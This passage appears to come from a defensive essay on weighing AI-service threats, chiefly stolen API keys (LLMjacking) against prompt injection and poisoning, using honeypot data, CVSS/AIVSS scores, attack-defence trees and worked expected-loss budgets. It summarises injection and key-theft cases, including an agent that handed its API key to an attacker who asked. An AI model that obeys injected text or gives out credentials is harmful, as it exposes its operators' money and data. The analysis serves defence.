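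Few prompts tried to manipulate the model. A generous count is 4,334, less than 8% of the total. This includes all questions about the model or the system, requests for earlier conversations, attempts to give the model a new persona and requests for forbidden content. Many of these prompts only asked for the model's name, and only 19 requested forbidden content, such as drug recipes.

A few visitors tried more ambitious attacks, such as reading cloud credentials or installing software that mines cryptocurrency. In 27 requests, visitors tried to insert a demand for Bitcoin into a model's instructions or conversation. In another 29, they tried to create a custom model under the name of a well-known one. On a real server, that could have poisoned the answers later users received.

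These percentages reflect the volume of requests more than the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, over a fifth of the total, while the typical address sent only two or three requests to each decoy it contacted. Some visitors were legitimate research projects that scan the whole internet.

Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect injection, but their decoys could hardly have attracted any. The decoys read no email and opened no web pages, so an attacker had nowhere to plant the text. They also had no users whose files an attacker might want. The result would therefore have been the same however common the attack is elsewhere:

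P(no cases seen | attack common) ≈ P(no cases seen | attack rare) ≈ 1

A result that is equally likely under both hypotheses is not evidence for either. The same problem affects the later stages of LLMjacking. The decoys had no model behind them, so thieves had no access to resell. The decoys therefore recorded the search for free models but not what thieves do when they find one.

The study is most useful to companies that run their own model servers. They can expect strangers to find an open server and test it every day. The shop rents its model and reaches it through the provider's login, so the study is of little use for judging the shop's risk.

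### What CrowdStrike's percentages measure

CrowdStrike's data come mainly from companies that run its security software. Its analysts look for suspicious activity on customers' computers, accounts and cloud systems, and send about 36,000 warnings a year. For activity involving AI, they record which MITRE ATLAS techniques the attackers used.

Techniques for gaining access to a model made up 16% of the ATLAS techniques that CrowdStrike observed. Techniques for disrupting or damaging a victim's AI systems, which ATLAS groups under "impact", made up 8%, and the most common of these was cost harvesting. Attackers most often got in through a valid account. These findings seem to support securing accounts and billing first.

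CrowdStrike doesn't give the total behind these percentages, so 16% could mean 16 observations out of 100 or 1,600 out of 10,000. The total also mixes attacks on AI systems with attacks in which criminals merely used AI, for example to write a script or build a fake company's website. If many more criminals started using chatbots to write scripts, the share for model access could fall even if thieves stole just as many keys. Because one break-in can involve several techniques, 16% of techniques is also not the same as 16% of attacks.

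CrowdStrike may also have mislabelled LLMjacking as cost harvesting. It defines cost harvesting much as MITRE does, but illustrates the trend with LLMjacking, which falls outside that definition because the bill is only a side effect. Mislabelling would help explain why cost harvesting ranked first in its category even though it was still listed as not publicly demonstrated in a copy of the ATLAS data from April 2026. The victim pays either way, but the ranking is weak evidence that many attackers run up bills out of malice.

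Prompt injection isn't among the top techniques CrowdStrike lists, which may partly reflect what its software can detect. Software on a computer can record which programs run, which files they open and where they connect, but these records can look much the same whether an assistant sent out a file because of a hidden instruction or because the user asked. A login from a new country or a burst of calls to a model is easier to notice, so CrowdStrike's data probably undercount injection relative to account theft.

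The report's most detailed case of LLMjacking, from May 2026, is more informative than the percentages. The thief had a long-term access key for a cloud identity, but the first attempts to run a model failed, partly because nobody had filled in a form the cloud host required. The thief used the key to set up a temporary session with administrator rights, then apparently submitted the form through the host's website.

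Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, about 1,700 a second, before automatic rate limits stopped most of the traffic. The requests varied widely in length and asked for many different models, which suggests they came from a reseller's customers. The thief also kept sending tiny requests to one large model, probably to check that the service still worked.

The form only delayed the thief, because the stolen identity had enough permissions to get past it. The throttling was more effective. The cost is unknown (Shivam, 2026, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*).

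### Recorded losses

Known losses from billing attacks are much larger than those from injection or poisoning, but mostly because losses from injection and poisoning have not been valued in money.

| Case | Known loss | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Mandiant's investigations | Up to $1 million at some organisations | Most often a stolen cloud credential |
| Railway's customers | $740,000 | An intruder took their AI keys from the hosting platform |
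| METR | About $600,000 in free credits | A broken login, then an agent that handed over its key |
| Software team in Mexico | $82,314 | A suspected stolen key |
| EchoLeak | None known | Researchers found it, and Microsoft fixed it |
| Poisoned training data or documents | None known | Experiments by researchers |

Every amount in the table is a charge for using models. METR's incident is the only one whose known steps include a message to a model, and its cost is known only because the attacker used the key to run up charges. If the attacker had instead persuaded the agent to hand over unpublished research, the harm might have been greater, but nobody could have calculated it exactly.

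The cost of an attack on billing is easy to measure because the provider has already calculated the bill. The costs of a data breach are harder to measure because they are spread over years and include investigators, lawyers, letters to customers and lost business. To estimate lost business, the company has to guess how many customers would have stayed without the breach.

The harm from false answers is even harder to measure. If someone plants an article that misstates a shop's returns policy, the shop can add up the refunds it honours, but it can't count the people who didn't get one and never came back. Customers also bear some of the harm, and they may not know that anyone planted the article.

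Even bills measure losses only roughly, since METR's credits were free and Google cancelled some customers' charges. The list price of stolen usage is also probably higher than the provider's cost of supplying it. But a bill leaves out the staff time spent on the investigation and any sales lost while the service was off.

The table is also biased toward incidents that victims chose to publicize. A small company with a shocking bill has good reason to post about it, because publicity may help it get a refund. A company that lost customer data through an injected email may prefer to disclose only what the law requires. The largest amounts are Mandiant's worst cases, not its average. The table therefore can't show that a typical billing attack costs more than a typical injection.

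### What the data can and can't decide

Stolen access has cost some organisations hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the risk is not just theoretical. OWASP's list ranks prompt injection first on the basis of practitioners' judgement, so the ranking is not proof that injection causes the most incidents.

Nobody yet knows which family of attacks succeeds more often against a typical service, or which costs more on average. A better honeypot could help answer the first question. Researchers could set up working assistants for invented shops, each with a public support address, fake customer records and a decoy API key. They would count the planted instructions that arrived, how many of those the assistants followed, and the attempts to use the keys. Because the same services would be exposed to both kinds of attack for the same period, the frequencies would be comparable. Attackers might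 treat an unknown shop differently from a famous one, so the researchers would need several kinds of decoy.

Figures for the average cost would have to come from providers and insurers. A provider could publish the share of business accounts with unauthorised usage each year and the median loss, without naming any customers. The cost of data breaches would still be hard to estimate, but insurers could at least report what they paid after incidents in which injection played a part.

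Until somebody publishes figures like these, any yearly probability the shop assigns to an injection or a stolen key is largely a guess. The shop can still use such guesses if it checks whether its decision would change if a number were ten times higher or lower. A spending cap that takes minutes to set is probably worthwhile across that whole range, whereas an expensive injection detector may be worthwhile only near the top.

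## How to divide a security budget among the threats

A company can decide what to defend first by using severity scores, attack-defence trees or expected loss. A severity score rates how bad a weakness is, and an attack-defence tree shows where a control would interrupt an attack. With expected loss, the company can compare what a control costs with the losses it would prevent. Only this method measures threats and controls in the same unit, money, but it needs probabilities that nobody knows well.

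### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a weakness by how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much that would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. Many security teams use the scores to help decide what to fix first. But *Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A score doesn't include how often attackers try or what a successful attack costs. CVSS also has no clear way to count a bill that rises while the service keeps working.

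Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) conclude in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* that CVSS barely separates attacks on language models too. They collected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven groups that included prompt injection, poisoning and model extraction. Three language models scored every attack, and the researchers checked the models' reasoning and averaged the scores. The attack vector, which records how close the attacker has to be, was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. Most attacks also needed no privileges and no action by a victim. Only attack complexity varied much.

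Their conclusion fits the components of the score better than the totals, since the eight poisoning attacks scored from 5.3 to 9.3. This spread still wouldn't help the shop, which can protect its document store but can't inspect its provider's model. An attack on retrieved documents scored only 5.9, while a backdoor attack on a model scored 9.3. The scoring methods also disagreed. OWASP's risk-rating method classed the attack on retrieved documents as critical, while SSVC, which uses a decision tree instead of a number, gave it medium priority. None of the seven groups covered stolen API keys, so the study doesn't show how CVSS would rank key theft against injection.

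Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest that future scores include success rates and details of the target. OWASP has since adapted CVSS to agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the CVSS score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F ÷ 10 × T) × M

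F is the sum of ten ratings, each from 0 to 1, for features such as autonomy, tool access and memory. T is 0.5 for a theoretical attack and 1 for one that attackers already use. M is 1 if defences are weak and 0.67 if they are strong.

Suppose a flaw scores 4.0 under CVSS, the shop's agent has an F of 5, and T is 0.97 because researchers have demonstrated the attack. With weak defences, the AIVSS score is 6.9. If the shop removes some of the agent's tools and memory, lowering F to 2, the score drops to 5.2. OWASP advises reducing the agent's features in this way when they account for most of a score, because patching the flaw alone would leave most of the risk.

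AIVSS is still a poor guide to spending. M never goes below 0.67, so a control that prevents 98% of a loss lowers the score by at most a third. OWASP warns that differences between scores don't correspond to financial loss, and tells readers to treat scores in the same severity band as equal. If the same rule applied to the ordinary CVSS scores from Moia and colleagues, impersonating a user and planting a hostile web page would tie.

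### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the steps that lead to it, with controls attached to the steps they make harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi built such trees for a hospital assistant and scored each step with the part of CVSS that measures exploitability:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV stands for attack vector, AC for attack complexity, PR for the privileges an attacker needs, and UI for whether a victim must act. Each takes one of a fixed set of values, and a higher score means an easier step. A simple attack over the network that needs no privileges and no action by a victim scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, which is the maximum.

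Nagaraja and Bahsi take the highest score when the attacker has several alternatives, because the attacker can choose the easiest route. They take the lowest score when the attacker has to complete several steps in sequence, because the hardest step limits the whole attack.

In their prompt-injection attack, the attacker first gains control over what reaches the model by one of five routes: malware on a user's computer (3.89), a hijacked account (2.84), a malicious authorised user (2.84), an intercepted connection (2.22) or a stolen API key (2.07). The attacker then delivers the injected text (3.89). Malware, the easiest route, and delivery both score 3.89, so the whole path scores 3.89.

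Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated the score with different sets of controls. They rated the cost of each control from 1 (a small change that one engineer can make) to 4 (a programme across the whole organisation).

| Controls | Getting access | Delivering the text | Path score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | – |
| Tie sessions to known devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
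| Harden all five routes | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails on prompts only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five routes and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

Hardening one route helps only a little, because attackers can switch to the next easiest one. Adding human approval to the hardened routes doesn't lower the score, since getting access is already as hard as delivering the text. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this finding as a way to avoid paying twice for the same protection, though they still value approval as a backstop for high-impact medical actions.

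At face value, the table shows better results for securing accounts and connections than for filtering prompts. The difference is smaller on the 0-to-10 CVSS scale. When Nagaraja and Bahsi include harm to patients' care, the full score is 7.5 with no controls, 5.9 with guardrails and 5.3 with all five routes hardened. The last two scores are both rated medium.

### When the attacker can already reach the model

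The preference for identity controls depends on the first stage of the tree, in which every attacker has to compromise an account or a connection, or already be an authorised user. That requirement is reasonable for a hospital assistant that only staff and patients can use. At the shop, anyone can type into the public chat or email the support address, so getting access scores 3.89 however well the shop protects its passwords.

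Hardening the other routes would still lower the shop's score under this method. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat delivery as complex if most of its routes are complex. Suppose we replace their malicious authorised user with an anonymous visitor and harden everything else. Three of the five routes are now complex, so the delivery score falls to 2.22 and the path score falls too. But the visitor would use the open chat window, which hasn't changed.

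If we instead assign delivery the complexity of the route the attacker takes, identity controls leave the path at 3.89, while guardrails alone still reduce it to 2.22. Guardrails therefore rank above identity controls for a public assistant, the reverse of the order for the hospital.

The rule for ties has a similar flaw. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat a tied vote as complex and call this conservative, but it lowers the estimated risk. In one of their illustrations, the attacker has two easy routes and the defender hardens one. The vote is now tied, so the delivery score falls from 2.84 to 1.62, although the attacker can still use the other route. When information is missing, the National Vulnerability Database instead assumes the worst case and gives a vulnerability published without details a score of 10.

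The method's score also ignores some of the best controls against stolen keys. Rotating keys and sending alerts leave it unchanged because neither makes it harder for an attack to succeed. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that both can still reduce the loss by shortening an attack. With a metered model, the length of the attack largely determines the bill. A spending cap or a limit on refunds would not change the score either, because the calculations treat the harm from a successful attack as fixed. Nagaraja and Bahsi also admit that CVSS cannot represent an attack that inflates costs.

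Their cost scale also can't give the price of a package of controls, because its levels are ranks and can't be added. Hardening all five routes takes six controls, from multi-factor login to stricter encryption, and has a listed cost of 2–3. The guardrails take three controls and have a listed cost of 1–3. Six medium-sized projects would probably cost far more than the table suggests.

Even in the hospital, identity controls aren't always more effective than other controls. In the tree for attacks on the orchestrator, the program that plans the assistant's steps, controls on what it may do reduce the score to 1.62 without hardening access, the same score as hardening every route. One of these controls is a list of permitted tasks, which works like the limits on tools that defenders against injection recommend.

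A tree is still worth drawing because it shows which controls would block several routes at once and which would leave an easy route open. The shop can then estimate how many dollars each promising control would save.

### A worked budget

Expected loss is the yearly frequency of an incident multiplied by its average cost. A control's yearly saving is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it. The figures in this example are invented, and only the method applies to a real company.

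| | Key theft | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 5% | 10% |
| Cost if it happens | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Control | A hard spending cap of $2,000 | A permission redesign that halves the damage |
| Price of the control | $500 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss with the control | $100 | $20,000 |
| Yearly saving | $4,900 | $20,000 |
| Saving per dollar spent | $9.80 | $2.00 |

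Injection is the larger risk by a factor of eight, but the cap saves almost five times as much per dollar as the redesign. The shop should therefore set the cap first, even though the redesign should get about 95% of the money. People debating which family of attacks to put first often confuse the order of purchases with the shares of the budget.

Ranking controls by saving per dollar can lead to the wrong choice when the budget is tight. With exactly $10,000, the shop can afford either control but not both, and the redesign saves $15,100 more than the cap. With less than $10,000, it can buy only the cap, and with $10,500 or more, it should buy both. In practice, a company this close to the limit would find another $500 or do the redesign in stages.

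The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which deals with the misuse of AI, starts from the historical frequency of similar events, adjusts it using case studies, and has specialists review the result. The study also tested one reviewer by giving him false estimates, with false reasons, for three of the twelve probabilities. A company could use the same test, because a reviewer who accepts a false estimate may be approving the others without much thought.

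The other uncertain input is how well a control works. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, credits a control only with the effectiveness that live tests support, using the lower end of a 95% confidence range. Suppose the shop's redesign blocks all ten attacks in a test. A control that blocked only 74% of attacks would pass the same test about one time in 20 (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so the shop should count on 74%. If the redesign blocked 59 out of 59, the shop could count on about 95%. Neither figure is much use unless the test attacks resemble real ones.

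### Where the order flips

The shop can find out how much its guesses matter by changing each one separately until both controls save the same amount per dollar.

| Input | Value in the example | The redesign comes first if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of key theft | 5% | Below 1.0% |
| Cost of a theft without a cap | $100,000 | Below $22,000 |
| Price of setting the cap | $500 | Above $2,450 |
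| Yearly cost of outages that the cap causes | $0 | Above $3,900 |
| Chance of an injection | 10% | Above 49% |
| Cost of an injection | $400,000 | Above $1.96 million |
| Price of the redesign | $10,000 | Below about $2,040 |

The first result follows from the cap saving $98,000 per theft. If the chance of a theft is p, the cap saves $98,000 × p ÷ $500 per dollar spent, which equals $2 when p is just over 1%. Even a perfect redesign would save only $4 per dollar at these prices, so making the redesign more effective would never put it first.

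The cap's lead over the redesign shrinks if two estimates are wrong together. If key theft is half as likely as estimated and injection twice as likely, the cap saves $4.90 per dollar spent and the redesign saves $4.00. For a busy service, outages caused by the cap are the factor most likely to reverse the order. If the cap wrongly blocks the shop's assistant for two days a year, at a loss of $200 an hour, it costs $9,600, which is more than it saves.

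Provider delays matter less. At the rate of the theft that supplied the reseller Jet Night, a ten-minute delay would add about $20,800 to the loss, and the cap would still save about $7.70 per dollar spent.

A control can also rank first without being worth its price. If the true chance of key theft is ten times lower than estimated, the cap saves $490 a year and roughly pays for itself in the first year. With the same error in the injection estimate, the redesign saves $2,000 a year and takes five years to pay for itself. The shop can therefore set the cap today, but it should check its injection estimate more carefully before spending $10,000 on the redesign.

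One control can reduce the savings from another. Suppose a detector costs $15,000 a year and stops half of all injections. Without the redesign, it saves $20,000 a year and is worth buying. After the redesign has halved the damage, the detector saves only $10,000 a year, which is less than it costs. The shop should recalculate after each purchase instead of ranking every control once and working down the list.

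An average loss also doesn't show whether one bad year could bankrupt the company. If a $100,000 bill would bankrupt a firm, it could reasonably pay more for a spending cap than the cap saves on average, much as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

### Four kinds of deployer

Moia and colleagues link the relevant threats to design choices, such as where prompts come from, which resources the model can reach and whether it keeps learning from new data. For companies that rent their models, the first two choices most affect how the threats rank. The rankings below are judgements based on the evidence for each kind of attack, and a company's own figures could change them.

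| Deployer | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tool | Hard cap and a narrow, short-lived credential | Phishing-resistant login | Approval for document changes | Injection detector |
| Public chatbot without tools or private data | Hard cap and a key restricted to a cheap model | Limits for each visitor | Approval for changes to help pages | Injection detector |
| Agent with access to mail and payments | Hard cap, with keys kept away from the agent | Limits on payments, recipients and data | Controls on documents and memory | Injection detector |
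| Model provider | Protection of model files and customers' keys | Safe defaults for customers | Resistance to injection and checks on training data | Controls on mass copying |

**An internal tool** that answers employees' questions from company documents is most like the hospital assistant. An outsider usually needs a stolen account to use it, so a better login reduces both injection and data theft. Many companies can cheaply add the tool to the login they already use for email. Document approval is the next priority, because one false article could reach the whole staff. If only employees can write to the tool's sources, the shop might estimate the chance of a harmful injection at 1% a year instead of 10%. The $10,000 redesign would then save only $2,000 a year.

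The order changes if the tool reads email or web pages from outside the company. Microsoft's Copilot was an internal tool, but the EchoLeak attack began with an email from an outsider with no account. A company with such an assistant should follow the order for an agent, even if the assistant can't make payments.

Anyone can try to manipulate a public chatbot, but they gain little by succeeding. If embarrassing answers would cost the company $5,000 and have a 30% chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is $1,500, so a $10,000 redesign could not pay for itself in a year. A flood of requests could cost the company much more.

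The company should set the cap before the per-visitor limits because a thief with the key can bypass those limits. It should protect the help pages next, since a falsehood planted there reaches customers who did nothing unusual. It can leave the injection detector until the chatbot gains access to something worth stealing.

**An agent with access to mail and payments** should get a spending cap first because it is quick to set, but nearly all the money should go to limiting what the agent can do. The agent should never have access to its own key, since METR's attacker obtained one just by asking. Detectors come last because an attacker who can send email can keep trying. They may still be worth buying if the agent has to combine outside messages with private files, since strict limits would make it much less useful.

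Human approval is the obvious safeguard for payments, but it may not keep up with growth. Srivastava works through a synthetic refund agent in which 1% of actions are unsafe and each one that gets through costs $200. The company accepts losses of up to $300,000 a year. The share of unsafe actions it has to stop is

required share = 1 − accepted loss ÷ expected loss without controls

or zero if that is negative. In a pilot with 300 cases a day, the expected loss without any control is $219,000, so the company doesn't have to stop any. At 1,644 cases a day, the loss rises to about $1.2 million and the company has to stop 75% of unsafe actions. Its staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. That stops only 31% overall and leaves a loss of about $828,000.

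The company could raise its capacity to 1,451 reviews a day or limit the agent to about 920 cases. A payment limit might be cheaper. If it cut the cost of each unsafe action from $200 to $50, the loss without review would be about $300,000, and the existing reviewers would reduce it to about $207,000. Attackers might respond by splitting one large refund into several small ones, so the company would also need a limit per customer. Checking payments afterwards doesn't stop any of them, but the company may recover some of the money.

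So a pilot can make a weak control look adequate. Srivastava requires new evidence when a company gives an agent more authority or less supervision, and allows only limited, justified extrapolation to higher volumes. A company can collect some of this evidence cheaply by running the agent in shadow mode, in which it proposes payments without making them. The shop could plant test injections in the mail and count how many produce a bad proposal.

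A model provider has to protect its unreleased models and its customers' keys as well as its own bill. If an intruder copies a model's files, changing a password won't undo the theft. If an intruder steals customers' keys, thousands of companies would share the loss. The provider should therefore spend first on securing the accounts and systems that can reach the models or the keys.

Safe defaults come next because one change protects every customer, including those who never open the billing page. An expected-loss calculation can undervalue them if the provider counts only its own costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100,000 customers each have a 0.5% yearly chance of a theft that costs $20,000. The combined expected loss is $10 million a year, and default caps that halve it would save $5 million. But if the provider refunds only a tenth of stolen usage, its own saving is $500,000,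 and a $600,000 project to introduce the caps looks like a waste of money. A regulator, or a large customer negotiating a contract, could make the provider bear more of the loss.

Resistance to injection and checks on training data belong in the same part of the budget, but a provider about to begin a large training run should check the data first, because it can keep improving resistance after release. Controls on mass copying come last because they mainly protect the provider's competitive position. A provider whose rivals are already copying its best model would have good reason to give these controls higher priority.
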